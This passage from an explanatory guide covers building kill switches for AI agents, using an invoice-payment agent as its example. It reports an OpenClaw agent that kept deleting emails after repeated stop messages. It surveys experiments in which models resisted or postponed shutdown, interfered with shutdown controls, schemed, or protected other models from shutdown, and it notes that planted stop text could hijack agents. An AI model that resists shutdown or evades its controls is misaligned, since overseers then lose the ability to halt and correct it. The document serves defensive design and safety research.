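The reviewer also needs the authority to stop the agent. IT Brew asks whether that decision belongs to the software's vendor or to the customer's chief information officer. The NCSC wants organisations to name the people responsible for an agent's operation and make sure they can halt it immediately. The invoice company should name someone for every hour the agent runs and let that person stop it without asking the finance director.

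OpenAI gives its staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, which is too long for an agent that can make a payment every few seconds. The invoice agent should pause before anyone investigates the alarm and stay paused until someone responds. If nobody does, the suppliers get their money a day late.

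## Designing the kill switch: what has to be cut

A pause protects the company only if the agent stops. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked her OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. It deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, and she couldn't stop it from her phone.

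The same instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue's real inbox was so large that the session outgrew the model's context window, the most text it can take in at once. OpenClaw compressed the earlier text to make room (compaction), and Yue's own diagnosis is that this lost her instruction. She had also tried to remove every standing instruction to "be proactive", but said she might have missed one.

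Willison reproduces her messages to the agent: "Do not do that" at 6:01 p.m., "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands throughout. "I had to run to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb," she wrote in a post quoted in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026). She stopped the deletions by killing every process on the computer.

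### Requests to the model and out-of-band stops

A harness can treat a typed "stop" as a command and abort the run, or it can pass the word to the model as more text. PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini like I was defusing* quotes an X user who told Yue that "stop" by itself would have aborted the run. She had sent only variations on it. OpenClaw's documentation now lists 20 English phrases that abort a run if the user sends one as a separate message, including all three of hers. It isn't clear which phrases worked in February.

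The longer list should help, but somebody in a panic may well type a phrase that isn't on it. An *out-of-band stop* works without passing through the model or depending on its cooperation. A phrase that the harness recognises qualifies, but it still needs the chat connection and the harness to be working. Killing the processes from the host computer doesn't depend on either. All Things How warns that users confuse OpenClaw's two stop commands. The one typed in the chat ends the current session, while the one typed on the host computer shuts down the gateway program that OpenClaw runs on.

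Even then, OpenClaw's documentation tells users to stop a background process by asking the agent to kill it. Stopping the process therefore depends on the model again, when the user has least reason to rely on it.

After the deletions, the agent apologised and saved a "hard rule" to its memory about getting approval first. That rule is only text for the model to read, like the instruction it had lost. A harness that refused every delete request until Yue pressed a button would have prevented the unapproved deletions even though the session had dropped her instruction.

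The NCSC published interim advice on agentic AI security on 20 August 2026. According to Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, operators should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent. The NCSC says this may take more than stopping the AI process, and recommends controls that quickly restrict the agent's network access and interrupt its communication with the model. Operators should also check whether important constraints could be lost during long sessions, and should repeat critical instructions without relying on prompts alone. Infosecurity Magazine reports that formal guidance will eventually replace the advice.

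### Nine layers

A complete stop for the invoice agent has nine layers. The times in this table are rough estimates for a company that has prepared each step.

| Layer | How to cut it | Time needed | What the cut guarantees | Assumption | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New runs | Turn off the scheduler and anything else that starts the agent | Seconds | No new run starts by a known route | Every route obeys the same switch | Current runs |
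| Running process | Kill it from the host | Seconds | That copy of the harness sends nothing more | No other program restarts it | Scripts it started, requests already sent |
| Child processes and other agents | Shut down the whole container or machine, and every agent that shares its logins or files | Seconds per machine, but perhaps hours to find them all | Nothing runs on those machines | The list of machines is complete | Work started elsewhere |
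| Credentials | Revoke them at the service that accepts them | Seconds to hours | The service refuses those keys | The service checks for revoked keys | Other keys, requests already accepted |
| Network routes | Block them at a firewall or proxy outside the agent's machine | Seconds | No traffic uses those routes | The block also closes open connections | Work on the machine, data already sent |
| Queued jobs and payments | Freeze the queue and cancel its contents | Minutes | Cancelled items never run | They haven't gone out yet | Completed payments |
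| Access to the model | Revoke the key for the model or block the route to it | Seconds | That model chooses no further actions | The harness has no backup model | Scripts that don't need a model |
| Stored copies | Lock or delete model files, saved machine images and settings | Hours to days | Nobody can start those copies | The inventory is complete | Unlisted copies |
| Footholds | Delete unknown accounts and jobs, and replace exposed keys | Hours to days | The footholds found no longer work | The search found them all | Any that the search missed |

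The kill switch has to block new runs first because many systems automatically restart a program that stops. If a clerk kills the invoice agent while the scheduler is still on, a new copy may be paying invoices a few seconds later.

The running process may also take longer to stop than the clerk expects. Kubernetes, widely used software for running containers, by default gives a program up to 30 seconds to shut down before killing it. An agent that pays an invoice every three seconds could pay ten more in that time. An emergency stop should skip this grace period or cut off the agent's access to the bank first.

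Child processes are programs that another program has started, and they can keep running after that program stops. If the invoice agent has written and started a short script to pay everyone on a list, killing the agent won't stop the payments, because the script needs neither the model nor the harness. Shutting down the whole container or virtual machine is safer than trying to identify every process inside it.

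Revoking a credential doesn't always cut off access immediately. Some services accept a token, a temporary digital pass, if its signature is valid and it hasn't expired, without checking whether the issuer has revoked it. An agent can keep using a revoked token on these services until it expires, so the company should find out in advance how its bank handles revoked tokens. The NCSC also counts open login sessions among an agent's credentials, and changing a password doesn't always end them.

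Some firewalls apply a new rule only to new connections, so an upload that has already begun may continue. The NCSC recommends denying network access by default and allowing only required connections, which leaves fewer routes to close in an emergency. At the strictest of its four levels, the model is hosted locally and there is no external network. The agent can do much less damage outside, but because blocking the internet wouldn't stop it from reaching its model, the operator needs another way to cut the agent off from its model.

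Vendors and trade publications also promote physical disconnection. Digitalisation World's *Stopping AI agents from running riot* describes an "air gap on demand" that cuts the connection as soon as security software detects an AI straying from its purpose. This could reliably stop traffic over that connection. But it wouldn't recall a payment or stop a copy of the agent in the cloud, and it might lock out staff who are working remotely to contain the incident.

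Freezing a payment queue stops only the payments still in it. The company needs to know how long after a request its bank will still cancel a payment, which may be hours for a scheduled payment but only moments for an instant one.

Cutting off the model stops the agent from making new decisions, provided that the harness can't switch to another supplier. Software such as LiteLLM makes switching easy, and many companies set up a backup so that their agents keep working during an outage. The backup would also keep a rogue agent running, so the kill switch has to cut it off too.

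No kill switch can guarantee that the last two layers are cut, because that depends on how well people search for what remains. OpenAI found a remaining copy of its research model ten days after it began stopping runs in July, and footholds are harder to list because the agent chooses where to leave them.

The company doesn't have to cut everything at the same speed. Every payment passes through the payment checker, a separate program, so a switch there can refuse them all, whether the request comes from the agent, a leftover script or another agent. Staff can then take longer to cut the other layers. But that switch wouldn't stop the agent from emailing the supplier database to a stranger, so outgoing mail needs its own switch.

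### Keeping the controls out of the agent's reach

A stop is unreliable if the agent can change it. The payment switch, the firewall rules and the list of approved suppliers should sit on a separate system, with logins the agent has never held. The NCSC advises operators to keep the agent, its supporting infrastructure and the model service apart where possible. It warns that agents may find weaknesses in the controls around them, and recommends several layers of isolation with regular checks.

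An administrator may undo the separation for convenience, by using the same password for both systems or storing the emergency login in a folder that the agent searches for invoices. OpenAI's agents got hold of credentials for the company's own monitoring tool. Staff may also lose access to the controls if the kill switch shuts down the login service they use to reach them.

An outsider who gets hold of the switch can halt the company's payments whenever they like. Requiring three approvals for every stop would prevent that but could take half an hour. It makes more sense to let one person stop the agent and require a second only to restart it, because a mistaken restart could set a rogue agent running again, which is worse than the delay from a mistaken stop.

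### Credentials that lapse

The short-lived credentials that the NCSC recommends are also a way to stop an agent. If the invoice agent's bank key expires every ten minutes, the company can stop the agent by refusing to issue another, even if nobody can find the process using the key.

If the agent receives a new key only when the old one expires, and the stop comes at a random moment, its current key will work for up to ten more minutes, or five on average. At 20 payments a minute, that allows up to 200 payments, or 100 on average. Many programs renew their keys early to avoid interruptions. If this agent renewed halfway through each key's life, the average would be seven and a half minutes, or 150 payments.

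The method fails if renewal is automatic for anyone who presents the current key, because a surviving script could then renew forever. A service outside the agent's control has to decide at each renewal whether the agent may continue. The agent could also use a valid ten-minute key to create a permanent account, so the key shouldn't have permission to create accounts or other keys.

Expiring keys can also stop agents that are working properly. If the renewal service fails, every agent that relies on it will lose access within minutes, and a clock that is wrong by ten minutes can make a valid key look expired. Very short key lifetimes make both problems more frequent.

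A proxy can avoid some of this by holding the key. The agent sends its request to the proxy, which adds the key and forwards the request to the bank, so the agent has no key to steal or pass on. Turner lists this among the NCSC's recommendations. Turning off the proxy stops payments immediately. While it is on, the agent can still misuse it by sending any request the proxy allows.

### Stopping when a signal goes missing

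Train drivers use pedals and handles that apply the brakes when released, and an agent can have a similar safeguard. A monitoring service sends a regular signal to the payment checker, which refuses all payments if the signal stops. The agent then can't keep making payments unwatched if the monitor crashes or somebody cuts its connection.

The signal has to come from the monitor. A signal from the agent would only show that the agent is running, and a rogue agent may be running without errors.

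Sending the signal less often, or tolerating more misses, reduces false stops but lets the agent run unwatched for longer. Suppose the monitor sends a signal every ten seconds, or 8,640 a day, and the network loses 1 per cent of them at random. If a single miss stopped the agent, the company would have about 86 false stops a day. If the checker waited for three misses in a row, the chance of losing any given three signals would be 0.01³, or one in a million. The company would then have about one false stop every 116 days, but the agent could run unwatched for up to 30 seconds, enough time to make ten payments. Real network faults tend to block consecutive signals, so false stops would probably be more frequent.

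A more dangerous failure is a signal that continues after monitoring has stopped. A simple timer might keep sending "all well" after the logs have stopped arriving. The monitor should therefore send the signal only after it has processed recent activity, perhaps including a harmless test event that the company inserts.

### Stopping one agent or all of them

Stopping one agent leaves other work undisturbed, but it isn't enough if that agent has passed its instructions or keys to other agents, as happened at OpenAI. Stopping every agent also stops any unidentified ones that are helping it, but a single false alarm can halt the whole company.

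A sensible unit to shut down is the group of agents that share a login, a memory store or a message channel. At the invoice company, that group includes the agent that keeps supplier records and the one that chases late payments. An agent that books meeting rooms with its own login could keep running unless it shows similar signs.

The company only has this choice if each agent has its own login, because revoking a shared login stops every agent that uses it. A group stop can also miss an agent if the group's list is out of date, for example because somebody connected the meeting-room agent to the supplier database last month and didn't add it to the list.

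### Halting at once or reaching a safe state

Engineers who design factory machines face a similar choice. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop:

- Category 0 removes power immediately, so moving parts may coast to a halt.
- Category 1 uses power to bring the machine to a controlled stop, then removes it.
- Category 2 also makes a controlled stop but leaves the power on.

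The standard permits only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop. A machine that still has power could move again because of a fault.

An agent's access to tools is equivalent to a machine's power supply. A category 0 stop kills the process and cuts its access immediately, even mid-task. A category 1 stop finishes or cancels the current step, then cuts access. Pausing an agent but leaving it its bank key is a category 2 stop. This is acceptable while the company quickly checks a doubtful alarm, but the company shouldn't treat the agent as stopped.

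Stopping an agent immediately can leave a task half finished. If the agent has sent a payment but not yet marked the invoice as paid, a restarted agent may pay it again. The company can guard against this by giving each invoice a permanent reference number and setting the payment checker to reject a second payment with the same number.

A controlled stop gives a rogue agent more time to act, and it's especially risky if the model does the cleanup. Ordinary software should complete or cancel the current payment within a fixed limit, perhaps five seconds. The agent then loses access whether or not the payment is settled. The limit can be very short for the invoice agent, because one unfinished payment is a small problem. An agent that controls industrial pumps may need a longer shutdown sequence, designed by people who understand the equipment.

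### Working out the damage before a stop

The number of actions an agent takes after it goes rogue is

N = r × (t₁ + t₂ + t₃)

where r is the number of actions a minute, t₁ is the time to detect the problem, t₂ the time to decide on a stop and t₃ the time to carry it out. Suppose the invoice agent makes 20 payments a minute, the monitor takes ten minutes to raise an alarm, staff take 30 minutes to decide, and the stop takes one minute:

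20 × (10 + 30 + 1) = 820 payments

Now suppose the agent had started a script with its own copy of the bank key, and the key works for another hour. If the script continues at the same rate, it makes another 1,200 payments after the company thinks it has stopped the agent, bringing the total to 2,020.

| Change | Minutes of activity | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 101 | 2,020 |
| Carry out the stop in one second | 100 | 2,000 |
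| Detect the problem in 5 minutes | 96 | 1,920 |
| Decide in 5 minutes | 76 | 1,520 |
| Use a key that lasts at most 5 minutes after the stop | 46 | 920 |
| Revoke the key as part of the stop | 41 | 820 |
| Revoke the key, and do so automatically at the alarm | 11 | 220 |

Every minute saved prevents 20 payments, whichever delay it comes from, so the company should start with the delays that are easiest to cut, which here are the surviving key and then the half-hour decision. A product that advertises a one-second kill button would prevent only 20 of the 2,020 payments.

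The order can be different elsewhere. Yue noticed the deletions and decided to stop them within minutes, but had difficulty getting to the computer. At OpenAI, more than five and a half hours passed between the alert of 19 July and the first stop. A company with good daytime staffing may still have a very long delay at night. If an alarm sounds at 7 p.m. and nobody looks at it until 7 a.m., the agent has time for 14,400 payments. The NCSC suggests that organisations may want to run experiments in office hours first, and extend them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective.

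Sometimes an outsider notices a rogue agent before its operator does. The NCSC encourages operators to make their agents' traffic easy to trace, for example by using internet addresses that others can look up and adding identifying information to outgoing messages. This can speed up detection if a victim is willing to contact the operator, but it helps little if the agent sends its traffic through somebody else's machines.

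Reducing r means fewer payments go out during every delay. The company receives about 1,000 invoices a day, or roughly two a minute over an eight-hour day, so it could cap payments at three a minute without slowing normal work much. Even with the surviving key and the slow decision, the cap would reduce the total from 2,020 payments to 303. Adding the automatic stop would reduce it to 33. The bank or the payment checker has to enforce the cap across all of the agent's keys, or the agent could exceed it by running several scripts.

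A spending cap can be even more effective. At $9,000 each, 820 payments total about $7.4 million, but a daily limit of $100,000 would allow only 11 of them a day. Neither cap requires anyone to notice that something is wrong. After the summer's incidents, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said that relying on detection after the fact "will not be enough".

### Actions that a stop can't reverse

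Killing the processes on Yue's computer prevented further deletions but did not restore what had already been deleted. To make actions reversible, developers have to prepare the agent's tools beforehand. A mail tool could keep deleted messages in a folder for 30 days, and a database tool could save the old value each time it changes a record.

Restoring everything from a backup is simpler but can cause new damage. If the company restores the previous night's version of its supplier database, it will lose the clerks' correct changes along with the agent's false ones. With the old values saved, the company can reverse the agent's changes alone, if the agent had its own login and the log records which changes it made.

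Some actions can't be reversed, such as a data leak or a payment that the recipient has already spent, so delaying them is more useful than trying to remedy them later. If the company held every payment for an hour before releasing it, none of the first 820 would have left when the stop took effect at 41 minutes. Staff could then cancel them all, as long as the stop also froze the queue and the surviving script couldn't unfreeze it.

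This protection would make every honest supplier wait an extra hour. Protecting data in the same way would also delay ordinary email, so the company may prefer to hold only messages with large attachments or new recipients. An agent could still get past that rule by sending the supplier list to an approved address a few names at a time.

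## Whether the model will accept being stopped

The switches in the previous section work without the model's agreement. The company would still prefer a model that accepts being stopped, because one that tries to keep working may find a gap in the switch, such as a key that nobody revoked. *Shutdown resistance* is behaviour by which a model prevents or delays its own shutdown. Researchers disagree about what causes it and how worrying it is.

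### Why almost any goal gives a reason to resist

Suppose the invoice agent's goal is to clear every invoice by 5 p.m. If a clerk stops it at 3 p.m., it will miss that goal, so it has a reason to prevent the stop even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. An agent that books meeting rooms has the same reason. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Philosophers call this *instrumental convergence*, meaning that certain intermediate aims, such as staying switched on, help with a very wide range of final goals.

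Krakovna and Kramar give a mathematical argument that trained agents may avoid shutdown in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). Suppose an agent is in a situation unlike any in its training, where it can either shut down or keep returning to some other state. Shutdown is worth 10 to the agent. Each visit to the other state is worth 1, and all the visits are worth 5 in total because the agent discounts later ones. The agent therefore prefers shutdown. If the values are swapped, so that shutdown is worth 1 and each visit is worth 10, the visits total 50 and the agent prefers to continue. The same swap works for any set of values that favours shutdown, so each has at least one counterpart that favours continuing, and more if there are more states to return to. If training is equally likely to produce any of these sets, the agent will probably avoid shutdown.

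The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, rejects that last assumption. Someone who has learned not to steal won't take a stranger's albino snake, even if they have never seen one. Models also apply what they learn in training to new situations, though imperfectly. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that knowing what most possible values would recommend tells us little about how a particular agent will behave.

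Thorstad also points out that an agent can have several goals, which may include doing what people ask. He gives the example of his dog, who wants to eat disgusting things but drops them when told to. Thorstad mainly asks whether shutdown resistance could lead to a catastrophe for humanity, so his doubts are less reassuring to a company that only wants an agent to stop making payments.

A present-day language model may not pursue goals in the required sense, since neither pretraining nor reinforcement learning requires it to plan how to maximise the number of cleared invoices. But reinforcement learning rewards finishing tasks, sometimes even when the model uses forbidden methods. That is a good reason to test a model for shutdown resistance, but not to assume it will resist.

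### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent would have a reason to accept being stopped. It models a robot whose only aim is to benefit a particular person, but which is unsure what that person wants. When considering an action, the robot can act immediately and bypass its off switch, turn itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

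Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2, and switching off is worth 0.

Acting immediately: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6

Deferring to a person who always chooses correctly: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Deferring is worth two points more because the person prevents the harmful actions. The robot doesn't need a separate obedience rule, since letting the person decide serves its own aim.

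Now suppose the person chooses wrongly with probability e, sometimes blocking a good action and sometimes allowing a bad one:

0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.2 × e × (−10) = 8 − 10e

Deferring is worth more than bypassing the switch, which is worth 6, only if the error rate e is below 20 per cent. At 10 per cent, deferring is worth 7, so the robot waits. At 30 per cent, it is worth 5, so the robot does better for the person by bypassing the switch.

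The threshold in this example always equals the probability that the action is bad. A robot that is 99 per cent sure the action is good will defer only to someone who errs less than 1 per cent of the time. If the robot is certain the action is good, acting is worth 10 and deferring is worth 10 − 10e, so it gains nothing by deferring and loses if the person makes a mistake.

A kill switch matters most when an agent is confidently wrong, but a confident agent has less reason to accept being stopped. Making the agent less certain would help, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes it less useful. They also describe a case where the agent should not defer. A self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to nursery should not let the toddler switch it off.

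#### When asking costs something or the agent knows more

The basic game assumes that the robot loses nothing by asking. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) examines what happens when sending a message reduces the robot's payoff. In the example above, a reduction of more than two points would make the robot act without asking, even if the person never made mistakes. An agent that has to wait an hour for a clerk has this sort of loss on every doubtful invoice.

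The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption. In their example, a person wants to delete some files with an AI's help. The person knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the AI knows whether the deletion program suits the old or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the program has these values:

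| | Program for old system | Program for new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the person should refuse on the old system, where running the program averages −1, and agree on the new system, where it averages +2. The overall average is then (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. It rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75 if the AI runs the old program without asking and asks only about the new program. The best plan therefore has the AI bypassing the switch half the time, even though the person is perfectly rational and the AI has exactly the same payoffs as the person.

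The problem goes away if the person knows everything the AI knows. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving the person only somewhat more information, or allowing limited communication, can make the AI defer less. The invoice agent reads far more documents than the clerk who supervises it, so a short summary with each request may not remove its reason to act alone.

All these versions assume the agent's goal is to benefit the person. A model with a backdoor, or one that learned to pursue its score, may have a different goal, and the game then gives it no incentive to wait.

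### Three ways to remove the reason to resist

In 2015, Soares and colleagues proposed four requirements for a *corrigible* agent, one that accepts correction. It should tolerate or help with attempts to change it or turn it off, and it should not deceive its programmers. It should also tend to repair broken safety measures and preserve people's ability to correct it as it develops.

#### Indifference to shutdown

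One proposal is to adjust the agent's values so that it gains nothing by resisting shutdown. If finishing the invoices is worth 100 points to the agent and being shut down is worth 20, the designer adds 80 points to the shutdown outcome so that both are worth 100.

But the adjusted agent also gains nothing by keeping the switch in working order. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe such an agent as, at best, indifferent between disabling its off switch and turning itself off. If deleting the switch's software would free some disk space, even that small benefit could be enough for the agent to delete it. The agent therefore wouldn't meet the requirement to repair safety measures. Developers also can't apply the adjustment directly to a language model, because its weights don't contain a list of outcomes and their values to edit.

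#### Learning that ignores interruptions

Interrupting an agent during training can teach it to avoid being stopped. If a clerk often halts the invoice agent during large payments, the agent may learn to avoid large payments or to avoid the clerk. In 2016, Orseau and Armstrong looked for learning rules that would lead an agent to behave as if nobody had interrupted it.

Some methods can do this because they learn about the best available action, even if the agent did something else. One of them, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of how good action a is in situation s, and moves it towards

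r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the immediate score, s′ is the next situation, γ is a discount on later scores, and the maximum covers every action a′ the agent could take next. An interruption changes what the agent does next without changing which action would have been best, so it needn't lower the estimate. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the result also requires limits on how often the agent is interrupted.

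This prevents interruptions from distorting what the agent learns, but the agent can still learn to disable the switch if that earns a higher score. The result also doesn't directly cover methods such as REINFORCE, which learn from the actions the agent actually took.

#### No preference about how long to run

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that, under six assumptions about rational choice, an agent that prefers to keep running will try to prevent its shutdown, and one that prefers shutdown will try to cause it. An agent that tries to shut itself down would be of little use. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) mentions an earlier design that would do so immediately if it could.

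Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out the request to stop. An agent might generally prefer to keep running but prefer to stop when asked. The request is also evidence that something may be wrong. Thornley doubts that developers can reliably train an agent to dislike tampering with its switch, and proposes instead that the agent should have no preference between outcomes of different lengths.

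Such an invoice agent would choose whichever of two one-hour runs clears more invoices. It would have no preference between running for one hour and running for eight, however many more invoices it could clear in eight. A small extra benefit added to one of those options would sway the indifferent agent but not this one, because the two runs would still differ in length.

Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents towards this behaviour in small grid worlds, where the agents collected coins and could press a button to delay shutdown. The agents learned to choose between short and long runs almost at random, and they collected nearly as many coins as possible in whatever time they had.

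Thorstad thinks this form of safety sacrifices a lot of performance. If a short run collects one coin and a long run collects 100, an ordinary agent takes the long run, while an agent that chooses each half the time averages 50.5 coins. The loss may be smaller for the invoice agent, whose working hours the company sets, than for an agent that has to decide how long a job needs. It remains unproven whether an agent with a browser and a bank key would keep this lack of preference.

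### Palisade's shutdown experiments

The best-known tests of real models come from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI agents. The full study, by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. *Existential Indifference* (2026) reports that the study included more than 100,000 trials with 13 models.

In Palisade's experiment, as Thorstad describes it, each model had to solve a series of maths problems and run a command to get the next one. Partway through, it received a warning that running the command again would shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of trials.

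In those trials, nobody had told the models to allow the shutdown, and it prevented them from finishing their assigned task. When the user's message included an instruction to allow it, resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 per cent when the message added that this applied even if the task was unfinished, and to 2 per cent only when the message stated that allowing shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

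Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that stricter wording raised Grok 4's resistance from 93 to 97 per cent, which seems to contradict Thorstad's figures. The difference is probably due to where the instruction appeared. Thorstad's figures are for instructions in the user's message, but Palisade also tried placing them in the system prompt. If so, this matters to operators, because they would normally put a standing rule about shutdown in the system prompt.

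Thorstad warns against drawing broad conclusions from a single task in which nobody could get hurt. He also points out that most of the resistance to explicit instructions came from one model. The second criticism doesn't apply to the trials without explicit instructions, in which three leading models resisted about nine times in ten.

### The ambiguity objection

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* proposes the simpler explanation that the models had conflicting instructions and didn't know which took priority. The researchers ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro with a stricter measure than Palisade's, counting any response other than immediately running the command as a failure.

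| Version of the test | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Told that shutdown comes before the task, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but told that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 runs. Under the last three versions, o3 and o4-mini also complied every time, in 500 runs each. Where no failures occurred, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent for Gemini and 0.6 per cent for o3 and o4-mini, by the 3/n rule.

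If self-preservation were driving the resistance to shutdown, the fourth version should have increased it, but it made no difference. Gemini's reasoning also often suggested doubt about the set-up. It questioned whether the message was part of the real puzzle in a third of the failures without any instruction about shutdown, and in 89 per cent of the smaller number of failures when the instructions said to allow shutdown.

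Google DeepMind concludes that the test provides little evidence of a drive to survive but doesn't rule one out. The company still sees a risk of accidents, because nobody can write instructions that cover every situation an agent will meet.

Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control* describes models that resist being stopped so they can keep pursuing their goals, and says training seems to make them "go hard" at tasks. Palisade had not claimed that the models wanted to survive. Its follow-up found that clearer instructions reduced resistance but didn't always eliminate it. When Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified prompts, they worked less well than DeepMind's own. Palisade accepts that most such experiments are existence proofs, which show that a model can behave in a certain way but not when or why it will.

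The two sides therefore agree on much of what happened but less on what it implies. A reader commenting on Google DeepMind's post argued that the incentive argument predicts that a model will prevent a shutdown to finish a task, and that explicit instructions only outweigh this incentive for now. Someone replied that a model that resists because a stop would ruin its current task is different from one that has learned to preserve itself in general. The experiments support the first description but don't settle whether the second is also true.

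The first is enough to cause trouble for the invoice company, because its agent always has a task to finish. The company should tell the agent that stopping takes priority, since this takes almost no effort. But an agent can lose even a perfectly worded rule during a long session, as apparently happened to Yue's agent.

### Newer models

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models in October 2026. It inserted six kinds of request to stop, each at ten different positions, into recordings of agents doing software work, and recorded each model's response. The models could ask the harness to check a digital signature on the request before deciding. The recordings covered 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections, which made 63,000 tests in total.

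The models failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of tests, depending on the task collection. The researchers had earlier run a smaller version without any way to verify the stop request. They also hid false stop requests in data that the models read while working, and the correct response to these was to carry on. The table shows the results for Terminal-Bench 2, a collection of command-line tasks.

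| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no check | Stopped for a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

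Without a signature check, ignoring a stop request may be a sensible response to unverified text. Qwen and Fable 5 often ignored real requests but almost never obeyed false ones, while Gemini usually obeyed both. If an operator trains an agent to stop whenever it reads the word "stop", any supplier could halt the agent's payments by adding a line of text to an invoice.

The check helped most models considerably, but some still refused to stop after it confirmed the request was genuine. In recordings of real developers' work, about 61 per cent of the failures followed a successful check. Kimi K3 verified one scheduled shutdown, then postponed it because it had finished its fix but not submitted it. In another test, it received a message to stop because its budget was nearly gone, and wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

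In the version without the check, the model carried on working without refusing or asking for a delay in 77 per cent of failures. An operator watching for an agent that argues back would miss most of them.

These rates don't measure how likely a real stop is to fail. The researchers blocked the models' commands and measured only whether a model complied after the request arrived, so a model that manipulated people into never making the request would get a perfect score. Language models acting as outside judges also easily recognised the benchmark tests as tests, but had more difficulty with the recordings of real work.

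#### What makes resistance more likely

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on office-style tasks with an approved route and a tempting shortcut. In one task, an agent had to finish some analyses before its machine shut down. It could request an extension or interfere with the shutdown controls. Other tasks involved taking someone else's money or computing power.

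The models took a shortcut of this kind in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of the cases. They took the shortcut in 17 per cent of their runs, compared with about 2 per cent for the other eight models. Blocking the approved route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. Stopping an agent when it has no permitted way to finish may therefore be riskier than stopping it during routine work.

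Giving a model a goal of its own can have a much larger effect. In *SchemeArena* (2026), an explicit long-term goal in the prompt raised scheming rates to between 74 and 81 per cent in four older models. In March, Google DeepMind found that models' efforts to save themselves nearly disappeared when researchers removed language stressing the importance of the goal, and that companies' real prompts almost never contained such language (Kahn, *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026). An operator can check its own prompts for such language in a few minutes.

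### Models that protect other models

Kahn's article mainly covers a study from UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz that tested whether models would protect one another. Seven models had to evaluate or manage another model at a fictional company, and doing the job faithfully would lead to the other model's shutdown. The prompts didn't mention protecting the other model, and Dawn Song, who led the research, says they didn't stress the importance of the task either.

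All seven models protected the other model in at least some trials. Gemini 3 Flash prevented the shutdown of a model it had worked well with in 99.7 per cent of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly objected openly and argued that the other model deserved an appeal. Gemini 3 Pro also interfered with its own shutdown more often when it had information about another model, in 31 per cent of trials compared with 1 per cent when it didn't.

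Song says the researchers don't know why the models behaved this way. The models may have been playing a role, copying patterns from their training data, or overgeneralizing what they had learned about avoiding harm. A real motive to preserve other models is also possible. The scenarios described the model's relationship with the other model, so these rates probably overstate how often this would happen between two office agents that only exchange invoices.

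The invoice company should still avoid making one agent responsible for stopping another. If it uses a model to monitor the invoice agent and that model reports a problem, the report should go to a person or trigger ordinary software that pauses the agent. The monitoring model shouldn't be able to cancel the pause.

### What acceptance adds to a kill switch

A model that accepts a stop can finish cleanly, report what it was doing and leave the controls alone. It also provides some protection if part of the kill switch fails. Developers therefore have good reason to include stop requests in training. The low rates of resistance for GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 with a signature check show that models can behave well when they can verify who sent the request.

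A model's willingness to stop offers a second protection if the kill switch fails, but it is easy to overestimate. Suppose the switch fails in 1 per cent of emergencies and the model refuses to stop in 1 per cent of tests. If the model refused equally rarely in emergencies, and independently of whether the switch failed, both protections would fail in one emergency in 10,000. But emergencies involve agents that have already gone wrong, perhaps because somebody removed their safety training or because they learned to pursue a score above everything else. If half of those agents refused, both protections would fail in one emergency in 200. Nobody knows how often rogue agents would refuse, and tests on well-behaved agents can't show it.

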